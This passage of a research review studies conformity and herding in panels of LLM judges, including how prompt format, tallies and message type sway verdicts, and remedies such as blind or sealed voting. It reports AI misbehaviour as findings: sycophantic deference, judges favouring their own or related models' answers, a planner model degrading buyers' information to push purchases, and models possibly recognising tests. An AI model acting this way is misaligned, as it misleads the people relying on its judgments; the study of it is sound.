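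The researchers also varied how many of the six agreed. They conclude that a larger majority produces more conformity, with a sharp jump when the last dissenter disappears. In their main example, Llama-3-70B's error rate fell from 70% to 33% as the majority shrank from six to three. But this majority was giving the right answer after a run of wrong ones, so the model erred by disagreeing with it, apparently because of the majority's earlier mistakes. The example therefore doesn't measure herding. Qwen2-72B's results didn't fit the conclusion either. In one set-up, a single dissenter raised the model's error rate from about 30% to 40%.

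In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) test the effect of dissent more clearly. They chose humanities questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly with a probability above 80%, then showed it other models' written arguments for a wrong answer. When one of the other models argued for the right answer, the share of correct answers that Llama abandoned fell by 54 to 73 percentage points.

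A judge that updates correctly on its peers' votes could also show a drop this large, so the drop doesn't establish that unanimity has a special effect on the model. Suppose a judge is 90% sure of A and treats each peer as independent and right 70% of the time. Four votes for B should make it 77% sure of B, while three votes for B and one for A should leave it only 38% sure of B, so one dissenter is enough to bring it back to A.

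The dissenter's argument may also have helped. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, the ally apparently gave only the correct answer, without an argument. An ally from the same group as the majority made almost no difference to conformity. When the majority came from the model's own group and the ally from the other, conformity even rose, from 16.7% to 21.4%. A lone vote for A in a bare tally may therefore protect later judges much less than a dissent whose reasoning they can read.

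### What the prompt contributes

Cho and colleagues compared several ways of presenting the same votes to GPT-4o mini. On factual questions, the model changed 22% of its answers when it saw how many agents supported each option, and 30% when it saw each agent's answer with a reason. On opinion questions, reasons made little difference.

When the model saw counts or percentages, its changes of answer depended on which side was ahead, but they hardly did when it saw reasons. On factual questions, the correlation between changing an answer and the size of the lead was −0.37 with percentages and −0.07 with reasons. The correlations are negative because Cho and colleagues measured the lead of the agents who agreed with the model. A bare tally may therefore produce fewer changes than a full record, but with a larger share of them due to herding.

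The model also changed its answer more often when the prompt listed the disagreeing agents first. This counts against the conjecture that models give too much weight to whatever comes last, at least within a list of votes.

#### Instructions to agree

An instruction can make following the majority part of the task. If a judge must help the panel reach consensus, voting for the leading verdict is a sensible way to comply, even when the judge would have chosen differently on its own. Its vote is then weak evidence about the item. An instruction to consider colleagues' views puts less pressure on the judge to agree, because it can consider a view and still reject it.

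None of these studies compares the same judges with and without a request for consensus. The nearest test is Cho and colleagues' system prompt "Please be agreeable", which had no measurable effect. GPT-4o mini changed 55% of its answers to difficult factual questions with or without it. But that prompt doesn't say what to do with other agents' votes, so a request for consensus could still have a large effect.

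Presentation mattered much more. The model changed 63% of its answers when the other agents had graduate degrees and gave reasons, and the prompt listed disagreement first. It changed 36% when they had high-school diplomas and gave no reasons, and the prompt listed agreement first.

#### A closing line and the source of a message

In a chat prompt, hidden tags mark each message as coming from the user, the model or an external tool. Kumarappan and Mujoo put the same arguments for a wrong answer into different types of message. They also tested a closing claim that all three peers agreed.

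| What Llama-3.1-8B saw | Correct answers it gave up |
|---|---|
| Three unnamed arguments in the user's message | 36% |
| The same, with a line saying that all three agree | 81% |
| The same, with the line and the peers' names | 76% |
| Named arguments and the line, as the model's own earlier messages | 98% |
| Named arguments and the line, as output from a tool | 98% |
| A user insisting on the wrong answer, with no peers | 44% |

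The closing line more than doubled the effect, although all three arguments shown to the model already supported the same answer. An interim tally is a similar line, so it might add to the influence of a full record even when it contains no new information.

The type of message mattered even more when the arguments were bad. Kumarappan and Mujoo also had the peers write deliberately weak, almost nonsensical reasons. Llama gave up 30% of its correct answers when these reasons came from named peers in the user's message, but 93% when they appeared as its own earlier messages and nearly 100% when they came from a tool. A sound learner would consider what the arguments said and how reliable their source was. A developer who passes earlier verdicts to a judge as tool output, perhaps just because the software makes it easy, may make them much harder to resist.

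#### No room to reason

These prompts ended with the words "The correct answer is (", so the model had to begin its reply with a letter. Bajaj and Tiganj allowed only "YES" or "NO" as answers, and Bito and colleagues accepted only a vote.

Soffer and colleagues repeated their experiment but told the models to reason before answering. Conformity to unlabelled wrong peers fell from 13.3% to 6.7%, and the gap between blue and green peers shrank from 12 points to 3. Since the models and questions were the same, this is good evidence that an answer-only format makes models easier to mislead. But reasoning may also weaken useful influence. Soffer and colleagues report that, in a study by Qu and colleagues, it made models less willing to accept a correct majority.

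### Training to agree

Many researchers trace deference to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce the kind of replies that people prefer when comparing its outputs. People often prefer replies that agree with them. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of the preferred reply. A model trained on these preferences can become sycophantic, agreeing with users at the expense of the truth.

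This habit could extend to peers' verdicts because a judge usually reads them in a message from the user, and may treat the majority's view as the one the user wants to hear. Bajaj and Tiganj suggest that training models to be cooperative could lead to this kind of deference. Soffer and colleagues suggest that such training may explain why their models didn't discount human participants the way they discounted other outsiders, though neither study tests the idea.

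To test whether models follow peers because RLHF taught them to please the user, Kumarappan and Mujoo compared chat models with their base models, which are trained only to predict text and have had no RLHF. Across four model families and three conditions, the base model gave up at least as many correct answers as the chat model in 10 of the 12 comparisons. Their results by message type also fit the theory poorly. If models follow peers to please the user, they should defer most to a user who insists on an answer, but Llama gave way much more often to tool output and to messages presented as its own.

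RLHF therefore isn't necessary for this behaviour. A base model can follow the peers for a simpler reason. In ordinary text, when everyone agrees on A, "The correct answer is (" is usually followed by A. The model can predict this without any tendency to agree with people.

These results don't rule out a role for RLHF in larger models, which may be better at separating what a text says from what is true. The models tested from all four families had 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading judges. The evidence on sycophancy, or agreement with users, is also mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites one study that found it in base models and another that did not find it in OpenAI's base models.

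A judge's own explanation won't reveal why it deferred. Weng and colleagues asked two models to explain why they had changed their answers, either to match the group or after the group had misled them. Llama-3-70B cited the others' influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B did so in only 7 of 260.

### Recognising the experiment

Many of these tests resemble Asch's, which are described in models' training data. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a critique of social simulations with LLMs, argues that a model may recognise the experiment and act out the result it expects. In its test, six leading models were given the instructions from 576 simulations and asked what each was for. They were right 65% of the time overall, and about 84% of the time for the 34 simulations of conformity and peer influence.

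The critique also includes a new version of Cho and colleagues' experiment. GPT-4o mini talked with other agents for four turns and had to work out their views, rather than reading a statement of what they had chosen. It changed its answer less often, and under some conditions the effect disappeared. Overall, the odds of a change were about 1.5 times as high in the original version. For example, if GPT-4o mini had changed 40% of its answers in the original version, it would have changed about 30% in the new one.

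This doesn't show that recognition caused the difference. The model also had less clear information about what the others thought, which would make a rational learner change its answer less often. The researchers tested recognition with much newer models than GPT-4o mini, and they didn't check whether models that recognised an experiment behaved differently in it. Recognition could even reduce conformity, because a model that recognises Asch's setup could infer that the majority is wrong. The new version wasn't entirely natural, because the researchers still told the other agents which answer to favour.

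The critique is also mainly about claims that LLMs behave like people, and it explicitly exempts research only on how a group of machines behaves. In a panel of judges, a later judge would see a line such as "three judges chose B" in practice, so the original version of the experiment is closer to an interim tally than the conversation is.

Live experiments avoid part of the problem because nobody scripts the majority. Tian and colleagues and Hashemi and colleagues both found herding in such experiments, so herding doesn't depend on a scripted majority. However, Hashemi and colleagues' agents may have recognised the Music Lab experiment, and neither study measured whether recognition affected the amount of herding. Researchers could test this by asking each judge, after its verdict, what it thought the prompt was for, then comparing the flip rates of judges that suspected a test with those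 of judges that didn't.

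## Do LLM judges have the costs and motives that shape when and how people vote?

An LLM judge doesn't avoid a quarrel or save a trip to a polling station by giving way to a majority, and it doesn't benefit if its verdict wins. The supporters in Yaish and colleagues' game have all of these concerns in some form, and the predictions about when they vote depend on them.

| What the game assumes | What a typical judge panel provides |
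|---|---|
| Voting costs the voter something | The operator pays for each judge |
| A voter can abstain | The judge must return a verdict, perhaps with a tie as an option |
| A voter chooses when to vote | The software sets the order |
| A voter gains if one option wins | The judge gains nothing from either verdict |
| Voters know that others will see the tally | The prompt may not mention later judges |
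| Some late voters follow the leader | Some later judges follow the leader |

Only the last row matches well.

### What remains when voting is free

If voting in the two-turn game costs nothing, a supporter of A who waited and now sees a 1–0 lead has no reason to rely on the undecided voter's vote, because adding a second vote might help. Voters then have no reason to free-ride, or to abstain while the result is open.

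You still have a reason to vote early. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. If the undecided voter can come only in turn 2, with probability q2, voting early gains you q2 on average, as in the earlier example. If q2 is 0.4, voting early raises your chance of winning by 20 percentage points.

Compulsory voting has the same effect as costless voting. A voter who must vote in one turn or the other bears the cost either way, so it cancels out and the gain from voting early is again q2. It therefore doesn't matter here whether computation counts as a cost to the judge, since a judge that has to return a verdict can't avoid it by waiting.

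The gain from voting early depends on the voter's stake in the outcome. If a win is worth s and a loss −s, the gain is s × q2, which is zero for a voter who doesn't care who wins. If the software fixes the order, even a voter who cares can't vote early. Judges in an ordinary sequential panel have no stake in the outcome and can't choose when to vote, so the model gives no reason to expect strategic early voting from them.

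The other prediction, that late voters follow the leader, requires none of these assumptions. The agents in Hashemi and colleagues' song experiment gave up nothing to take part, had no favourite to promote and acted in turn, yet they herded strongly. Such evidence supports the comparison with elections on this prediction, but not on the one that requires those assumptions.

### The operator's version of the problem

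The operator of a panel pays for every judge and presumably wants the right verdict, so the operator faces a choice like the one Anthony Downs described for citizens in 1957. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025) explains that a rational voter compares a fixed cost with a benefit that arises only if the vote is pivotal. In a national election, the chance of being pivotal is so small that it's hard to explain why more than half of Americans vote for president. In a blind panel of five judges who are each right 70% of the time, any one vote is pivotal 26% of the time.

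An operator who calls these judges one at a time can stop as soon as three agree. This never changes the majority verdict, and if the judges' errors are independent, it takes 3.9 calls on average instead of five. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) considers the harder question of whether another judge is worth calling while the result is still open. A judge may be worth paying for only on items that divide the panel, and a judge with a different name or prompt may just repeat what the panel already said. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), which uses LLM judges to predict the results of A/B tests, panels of 16 votes carried only as much information as 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes.

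When a panel stops at 3–0, no judge has decided to abstain, so the record is not evidence of judges' motives, even though it looks like an election in which the last two voters stayed at home.

LLM judges can sometimes avoid taking sides. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) let four families of open models declare a tie between two answers, and they did so in only 3.4% of judgments on average. Another model, Falcon 40B, declared a tie 88.5% of the time, and the researchers left it out of their main analysis. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that models are usually right when they decline to answer a question, but that they often answer questions that have no answer. It also found that more accurate models are no better at declining when they should.

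A judge that declares a tie has already read both answers, so it saves no effort, unlike a citizen who stays at home because the race is safe. To find out whether a tally affects abstention, researchers would have to offer judges a "pass" option and check whether they use it more often at 3–0 than at 1–1.

### Does copying save effort?

A judge that copies the leading verdict could skip comparing two long answers. People find such comparisons tiring and models presumably don't, but training that penalises effort can have a similar effect.

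In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a system in which two agents take turns on a maths problem. One plans, the other carries out the steps, and training rewards them together for a correct final answer. During training, the second agent contributed less and less, often returning a blank or summarising what the planner had just written. After training, the system's score on a standard set of maths problems had slipped from 75.0 to 74.4.

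Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to the training formula, which divides the learning signal for each turn by the number of turns in the attempt. If one successful attempt takes two turns and another takes four, each turn of the shorter attempt gets twice the weight, and the model learns to finish quickly. This pressure toward brevity should come only from successes, because the formula gives short failures a larger penalty than long ones, although Zhang and colleagues say that it favours short attempts even when both fail. Removing the division reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

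*Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) trained a model to give an answer after reading several candidate solutions. The model's reasoning soon shrank, often to just a repetition of the format instructions. A version trained without any reasoning was only slightly less accurate, so there was apparently little left to work out. A judge trained on prompts that include earlier verdicts could likewise learn to copy them without reasoning, especially if they were usually right. Skipping the reasoning is the only sense in which a model could be said to copy to save effort. Such a judge would do badly on the items where the earlier verdicts were wrong.

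Shortcuts like this come from training. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tested whether models also take them in response to a particular prompt. They gave three models the tedious task of finding an identifier by following a chain of three facts scattered among irrelevant log entries. Every prompt also contained a wrong identifier, presented as a preliminary guess. When the prompt included no peers, the models adopted the guess in at most 2% of trials.

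In other conditions, the model read in its prompt that a team of named auditors would check its work and had already agreed on the wrong identifier. With two auditors, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% to 23% on the tasks involving software bug reports. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the auditors' answer.

The failure that Shehata and Li call loafing, by analogy with people who work less hard in a group, looks more like deference. They scored how many of the three facts the model cited in its written reasoning, and with two auditors GPT-5.4 still got 68% of the maximum, down from 99%. If it had copied to avoid the work, it would have skipped the derivation. It seems to have done much of the work and then often failed to use it.

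This evidence is limited because the scores are averages over many trials and another LLM assigned them. On a different set of tasks, GPT-5.4 wrote down very little of its derivation even when it got everything right, so its written reasoning isn't a reliable record of its effort. A more direct test would count the tokens a judge uses for reasoning with and without a tally. If copying saves effort, judges should reason less at 3–0 than at 1–1, and least when they agree with the leading verdict.

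### When the prompt states a cost

Researchers can also write a cost into the prompt. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play a game with the same structure as an election, in which each player pays individually toward a shared result and sees what the others have paid.

Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds they contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool. If the pool ends below 120 units, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining units with a probability that the researchers varied from 0 to 1.

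When the risk is zero, contributing only loses money, but four of the five models still contributed. Replacing phrases such as "climate account" with neutral wording didn't change this, but most models contributed less when the prompt stated that only their own final payoff mattered. In a separate conversation, several models could correctly identify which strategy paid more at a given risk, but their contributions hardly changed with the risk.

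The closest parallel to a decided election came when a model played with five scripted partners. If the partners never contribute, the model can add at most 40 of the 120 units needed, so every contribution is wasted from the start. If each partner always contributes 4 units, they reach the target in six rounds without the model's help. In both cases the best strategy is to contribute nothing, but no model did that consistently. Two models kept contributing after the outcome was settled.

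Unlike the models, people in the jar experiment almost always kept their money when their vote could no longer affect the result. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because they had to add up the running total from the history. Still, it suggests that just telling an LLM judge that votes are expensive wouldn't make it ration them as people do.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), however, found that reasoning models often free-rode in a similar game, keeping their tokens while others contributed. A cost can therefore influence an LLM, but how much depends on the model and on whether the prompt gives it a reason to care about its own payoff. Judge prompts usually don't mention a payoff.

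In an experiment from research on queues, four customers decide in turn whether to buy a product with a delivery delay. Some know its true value. The others have to guess from the waiting time, which is longer if earlier customers bought, so a long wait makes buying less attractive but also suggests that the product is good. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used LLMs to repeat experiments on people, and this was the only one in which no model reproduced all the original results. In some cases, this was because the simulated customers who knew the product's value didn't choose consistently enough for later customers to learn much from the wait.

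Some simulated elections let LLM agents abstain, but the abstentions show how a model portrays human turnout. In *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025), each agent has a demographic profile and decides whether that person would vote, so the model is not withholding a vote of its own.

### Judges that favour one side

It is easier to find evidence that LLM judges have something like a stake in the outcome than evidence that voting has a cost for them. In the voting system of Tian and colleagues, where models vote on one another's answers, GPT-5 gave most of its votes to its own answers. When the researchers replaced anonymous labels with the models' names, that share rose from 81.0% to 88.4%, and GPT-5's answer won on 40.9% of the questions, up from 29.8%. Ties rose from 14.1% to 23.2%, and in 43 of the 46 ties at least two models had voted for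 themselves.

*NomicLaw* (2025) found a similar tendency in groups of LLM agents that proposed rules and voted on them. When all the agents ran on the same model, they cast an average of 87% of their votes for their own proposals with Llama 2, 74% with Qwen3 and 55% with Gemma 2.

A model may vote for its own answer because the reasons that led it to write the answer also make it convincing, not because it wants to win. The effect of names is a stronger sign of such a motive, since a name isn't evidence about a chemistry question, but GPT-5 might also take its own name as a sign of a strong author.

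Judges on an ordinary panel may favour answers from related models, even though they don't write the answers themselves. Awuni and colleagues tested this with 9,312 judgments by models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. Each judge saw only answers by other models, including some from its own family.

Awuni and colleagues took one family's answers at a time and compared the support they got from the related judge with the support they got from the other three. Judges from all four families favoured their own, by 3.4 percentage points for Llama, 7.6 for both Qwen and Yi, and 8.4 for Gemma. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for human opinions of the answers. Simply measuring how much a judge prefers its own family to the rest is misleading, because Qwen wrote the best answers and a fair Qwen judge would prefer them too. By that measure, Qwen looked strongly biased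 and Yi not at all.

Judges may prefer related models' answers largely because the text is familiar. Each token of a related model's answer was about twice as predictable to the judges, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, but familiarity is a simpler explanation than loyalty.

We could tell whether a judge wants answer A to win or just likes its style by seeing how it behaves when others can see its vote. A judge that wants A to win has a reason to vote sooner or argue harder when it can sway others, while one that just likes A's style will vote the same way regardless.

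A judge that favours certain answers can still sway a visible tally as a partisan would, even if it has no plan to influence the result. Suppose two answers are equally good, and one judge picks the answer from its own model family 57% of the time while four others are equally likely to pick either. In a blind panel, the biased judge decides the result only when the others split two–two, which happens 37.5% of the time, so the favoured answer's chance of winning rises by about 2.6 percentage points. If the biased judge votes first and everyone follows, it rises by the full 7 points.

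### Voting to influence later voters

LLMs can plan this kind of influence when told to. In Arghal and colleagues' car-buying experiment, another LLM acted as a planner and chose how reliable each buyer's private message would be. The researchers gave one version the goal of getting buyers to purchase the car whether or not it was good, and penalized it for moving the reliability away from a standard level.

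This planner spent heavily when opinion was running against the car, made the messages less reliable when opinion was almost evenly divided, and stopped spending once buyers clearly favoured the car. For most states of opinion, its choices were within 10% of the mathematically best policy, even though that policy is far from obvious. When the car was bad, the planner reduced the buyers' welfare by 40% to 50%. It did this by making the messages less reliable, since the rules didn't let it lie or cherry-pick. Planners that ignored the effect of each purchase on later buyers achieved much less.

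So LLM judges are able to exploit a herd. But the planner had an explicit goal, a budget and control over every buyer's information, whereas an early judge has one vote and an instruction to pick the better answer. The result is a reason to worry about panels in which a judge has been given, or has picked up, some other goal.

Knowing that others will see its vote may not be enough by itself to change how an LLM judge votes. In one condition, Shehata and Li told models that a single auditor would check their answers, without saying what the auditor thought. Accuracy changed by at most 4 percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and task. In the ninth, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98% to 25%. But an auditor who corrects mistakes differs from an undecided voter, and the models had nothing to gain by misleading the auditor.

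Direct tests of strategic voting by LLMs have barely begun. In *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark of 600 small elections with three to five options. The model gets a ranking of the options to treat as its own preferences and sees the other four voters' ballots. Suppose A and B have two votes each, B wins ties, and the model prefers C, then A, then B. An honest vote for C elects B, so the model gets a better result by voting for A. The researchers report how well simple strategies do. For example, a random ballot improves the result in 22% of the elections where improvement is possible. The researchers don't report results for any LLM, and they found no peer-reviewed study that had measured whether LLMs vote strategically.

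Even if the benchmark had results, it would cover only part of the problem. Its voter is like the last judge on a panel, who can exploit the tally but can't influence anyone else's vote. When there are only two answers and the majority wins, the last judge can't gain by voting for the answer it likes less. An earlier judge could gain from doing so only by influencing later judges.

A judge that wants only the right verdict can also have a strategic reason to vote against its own reading. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed this in 1998 for juries that must be unanimous, as *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (2026) explains. Suppose five blind judges, each right 70% of the time, must all agree before a post comes down. If you think the post is fine, your vote matters only when the other four vote to remove it. If they voted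 honestly and the judges' errors were independent, the post would deserve removal 93% of the time in that case, so you should vote to remove it too. But if every judge reasons like this, a unanimous vote is weak evidence that the post should come down.

Researchers could test whether an LLM judge's verdict depends on the chance that its vote will be pivotal. They could tell judges that cannot see the tally that the panel needs either a majority or unanimity, and change nothing else. A judge that simply reports its own assessment will give the same verdict under both rules.

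No published experiment appears to test whether LLM judges vote early to sway later ones. Tian and colleagues' system comes closest to the conditions for this, since its models vote when they are ready, tend to back their own answers and can see the tally in one version. An early vote is also worth more in that version. But a model may vote first because it is fast, and the published measures don't distinguish this from strategic voting.

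A proper test would let judges vote or wait in each round. It would independently vary whether the prompt gives a judge a reason to want one answer to win and whether later judges will see its vote. A strategic judge should vote earlier only when both are true. If judges vote earlier whenever they are told that later judges will see their votes, even when they have no reason to want one answer to win, something other than strategy must explain it.

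## Does hiding or delaying the tally help, and what does it cost?

An operator can stop judges from herding by leaving the earlier votes out of their prompts. This also removes information that could lead a mistaken judge to the right verdict, so it may reduce accuracy.

Governments make a similar choice about what to reveal on election day. Germany, France and India let officials announce turnout every few hours but not how people voted, while China and Israel forbid announcing either until the polls close.

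### Disclosure rules in elections

*Information Disclosure in Elections with Sequential Costly Participation* (Vorobyev, 2020) compares three rules for what later voters learn: nothing, how many people have voted, or the full count.

In the smallest version of the model, two people can vote, one after the other. Each supports A with the same known probability and B otherwise. Nobody changes sides, so a rule can affect the result only by changing who votes. The cost of voting varies from person to person, up to half the value of winning, and a coin toss settles ties.

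When the count is public, the second voter abstains if their favourite is ahead and votes otherwise. When only turnout is public, the second voter can see whether anyone has voted but must guess for whom. These are A's chances of winning in equilibrium.

| Chance that each voter supports A | Nothing disclosed | Turnout only | Full count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 16% | 14% |
| 40% | 44% | 45% | 42% |
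| 60% | 56% | 55% | 58% |
| 90% | 77% | 84% | 86% |

The favourite does best when the full count is published, because a late supporter can vote after seeing that the first voter backed the other side or abstained. The underdog does worst with the full count, and its best disclosure rule depends on how far behind it is. At 40% support, it does slightly better when only turnout is published, because its early supporters then vote 90% of the time, compared with 71% when nothing is disclosed. At 10% support, it does better when nothing is disclosed.

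Vorobyev found that, with more than a few voters, publishing the full count is best for voters on average, and publishing turnout alone makes almost no difference unless one side is far ahead. In *Large elections and interim turnout*, Mamageishvili and Tejada (2023) also found an equilibrium in which publishing the first group's turnout leaves each option with an even chance of winning, just as publishing nothing does.

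A public count is useful in these models largely because people can see from it when they don't need to vote. The most extreme case is in *Assessment Voting in Large Electorates* (2017), where nobody else votes if a large enough first group has to vote and officials publish its count.

A panel can get this saving without showing its judges the tally. The operator, who pays for the votes, can watch a hidden tally and stop the voting once three of five judges agree. The main argument for disclosure in costly elections therefore doesn't apply to LLM judges.

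Telling judges how many have voted is also of little use. If every judge must vote, "three judges have voted" doesn't indicate which answer is better. It may even do harm, since six silent reviewers raised the average false-alarm rate by 20 points in Hu and Qu's experiment.

### Blind voting

When judges can't see the tally, a mistaken judge doesn't change its verdict. The panel still corrects the mistake, because the other judges outvote that judge when the operator counts the votes.

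The closest test of blind against informed voting in 2026 is *POIROT*, in which agents vote on which part of a system caused a failure. *POIROT* took the vote at four stages and averaged the results over nine combinations of model and setting.

| What each agent had done before voting | Change in accuracy from the previous stage |
|---|---|
| Read its own log of the session | – |
| Written its own report | +8.6 points |
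| Read a summary of everyone's reports | −12.9 points |
| Questioned the other agents | +0.4 points |

Voting worked best after the evaluators had written their own reports but before they read anyone else's. Only at this stage did the group beat a single LLM evaluator in all nine combinations. Questioning broke up much of the unanimity that the shared reports had produced, but it didn't restore the lost accuracy. In the simulated investment firm, groups were still 17 to 35 points less accurate than when they voted blind.

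The average loss of 12.9 points comes almost entirely from the investment firm, and the agents read reports instead of a tally. Tian and colleagues tested a live voting record but didn't report the group's accuracy when the record was visible. No published experiment appears to compare the same judge panel's accuracy with and without a bare running count.

Blind voting can't remove the mistakes that judges share, which is why Kohli's nine blind judges were worth only about two independent ones. In Hu and Qu's experiment, a majority of the six solo verdicts wrongly flagged 21.6% of the harmless items, compared with the 8.6% expected if the judges had erred independently at the same individual rates. But the blind panel still did far better than the same six judges did after reading peers' wrong verdicts, when they flagged every harmless item.

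The operator can also use a hidden tally to decide which verdicts to check. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), seven judges scored answers blind, and the researchers then replaced one judge's vote with the result of an outside check. This raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points on 4–3 votes, which were 16% of the total. It couldn't change the verdict when at least five judges agreed, because one vote can't overturn a 5–2 majority. An operator who checks only narrow votes will therefore miss mistakes that nearly all the judges make.

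### Sealed votes

On a public blockchain, nobody can simply leave the earlier votes out, because everyone can read the record. Voters can seal their votes instead.

*TRUST* (2026) proposes such a scheme for AI auditors. Each auditor combines its vote, "pass" or "fail", with a random number and publishes a hash of the two, a short code that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The random number stops others from working out the vote by hashing "pass" and "fail" and seeing which one matches. After the deadline, the auditors publish their votes and random numbers, and software checks them against the hashes. An auditor might withhold its vote if the others are going against it, so any auditor that doesn't reveal its vote loses its deposit.

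Some blockchain organisations already hide the tally during voting. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) describes how Illuvium keeps votes encrypted until voting ends. It also cites work by Austgen and colleagues showing that private voting reduces the tendency to vote with influential members. Hiding the tally should also make "vote sniping" harder, since a voter needs to know the count to cast a deciding vote at the last second.

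Shutter, an add-on for the voting platform Snapshot, encrypts votes until the poll closes. However, *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) concludes that the evidence on such tools isn't yet strong enough to show how they affect social influence.

A company that runs all five judges doesn't need cryptography to hide the tally. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) points out that the software coordinating the reviewers can withhold the votes until the deadline. Sealing votes cryptographically is useful when different parties supply the judges and don't trust whoever collects the votes. It doesn't stop those parties from agreeing on a verdict in private.

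Delaying the tally reduces accountability only slightly, because the operator can publish every vote once voting has closed. If the judges belong to different parties, publishing their names may lead to retaliation or pressure in later votes. *Deliberative Curation* suggests a compromise in which votes stay anonymous but each voter can verify that its own was counted.

### A solo verdict first, or a shuffled order

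Some systems, such as *Reasoning Jury* (2026), have judges record independent verdicts before they see each other's and deliberate. The moderator in *Reasoning Jury* can't see the problem or the proposed solution, so it can't hint at the right answer.

Recording a verdict first doesn't seem to make a judge stick to it. *POIROT*'s agents all wrote their own reports before reading the others, and Hu and Qu's judges all judged the item alone before seeing their peers' verdicts. The record is still useful because the operator can count the solo verdicts even if judges later change them. If the majority changes after the judges see the tally, the operator can send the item for an outside check. Hu and Qu suggest giving less weight to votes that change sharply after judges see shared information, though they haven't tested this. Collecting verdicts both before and after judges see the tally takes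 a second round of calls.

Shuffling the order stops the same judge from always going first, but it doesn't reduce herding. In the earlier example, a judge picks its own family's answer 57% of the time when two answers are equally good. If that judge always votes first and everyone follows, the favoured answer's chance of winning rises by 7 percentage points. In a random order, the judge goes first one time in five, so the rise is only 1.4 points, which is less than the 2.6 points in a blind panel.

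But a panel that always follows its first voter is only as accurate as one judge. If each judge is right 70% of the time, the panel is too, while a majority vote of five independent, blind judges would be right 84% of the time. Shuffling makes a sequential panel fairer across many items, but no more accurate on any one of them.

### Telling judges to ignore the tally

If judges must see earlier verdicts, the easiest remedy is to tell them to disregard those verdicts. Hu and Qu tried this after peers with wrong verdicts had changed Qwen2.5-7B's. An instruction to think independently restored only 44% of the changed verdicts. A message about accountability restored 28%, and a control message urging vigilance restored 19%. The ranking of the three messages varied with the dataset and the direction in which the peers pushed the model.

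Kapetanovic and colleagues included a warning in GPT-4.1's prompt from the start, telling it to disregard earlier scores and attempt numbers. On one summary, information about an earlier attempt lowered GPT-4.1's rating by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt and 0.46 with the warning. With the warning, it no longer mattered whether the earlier score was high or low, but the rating still fell. Step-by-step analysis didn't help either.

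The warning worked better on the text-message campaigns. These figures are GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 219 messages for which the researchers chose a wrong label at random.

| Prompt | Wrong label hidden | Wrong label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76% | 68% |
| Step-by-step analysis | 68% | 63% |
| Warning | 74% | 74% |

With the warning, the wrong label had no measurable effect on accuracy, although the margin of error is about 5 points either way. On the 222 messages that the company's previous classifier had got wrong, hiding the label worked better than telling the model to ignore it. GPT-4.1 corrected 11% of these mistakes when it saw the old label without the warning, 23% when it saw both, and 30% when it saw the warning but not the label.

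### Resistance and receptivity

All these tests measure whether an instruction keeps a judge from following wrong verdicts, but an instruction that does so may also make the judge ignore right ones. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) measured both effects in 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters.

Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, it saw four scripted peers who all gave the same wrong answer. Resistance is the share of these questions on which the model kept its right answer. If it was wrong, it saw four peers who all gave the right answer. Receptivity is the share of these questions on which the model switched to the right answer.

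Four wrong peers overturned 23% of right answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam; 55% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions; and 71% on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts without offering options. Models with more knowledge abandoned right answers less often, but larger models were no less likely to do so. Some of the overturned answers were lucky guesses, but when Hussain and Nielbo counted only answers that models had kept against one wrong peer, four wrong peers still overturned 15% on MMLU and 34% on GPQA.

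They then tested six remedies, including two that Weng and colleagues had proposed. These are the average results on MMLU.

| Remedy | What it adds to the prompt | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75% | 60% |
| Devil's Advocate | One peer dissents with a different wrong answer | 76% | 56% |
| Question Distillation | Focus on the question and the facts | 80% | 54% |
| Empowered Persona | You are a confident, independent expert | 79% | 50% |
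| Anchored Reconsideration | Change your answer only for a specific reason | 80% | 49% |
| Reflection | Reconsider the question on its own merits | 83% | 44% |
| Reasoning first | Work through the question step by step | 78% | 62% |

Every remedy that demanded an immediate answer made models more resistant to wrong peers but less receptive to right ones. Reflection raised resistance by 8 points and lowered receptivity by 15. Hussain and Nielbo wrote Anchored Reconsideration to avoid this problem, but it didn't. A model with no other way of checking can't tell a confident wrong peer from a confident right one, so it applies an instruction to lean away from peers to both.

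In a plot of receptivity against resistance, the five quick remedies and the untreated models fell close to a straight line on each dataset, but the tradeoff varied somewhat by remedy. On MMLU, models lost about 1.1 points of receptivity for each point of resistance they gained with Question Distillation, compared with about 2 for most of the other remedies.

Reflection would therefore make a judge more accurate on questions like these only if unanimous peers misled it nearly twice as often as they could correct it. In a competent panel, unanimous peers are more likely to correct a judge than to mislead it. When eight of Kohli's judges outvoted one on the first dataset, the eight were right 79% of the time.

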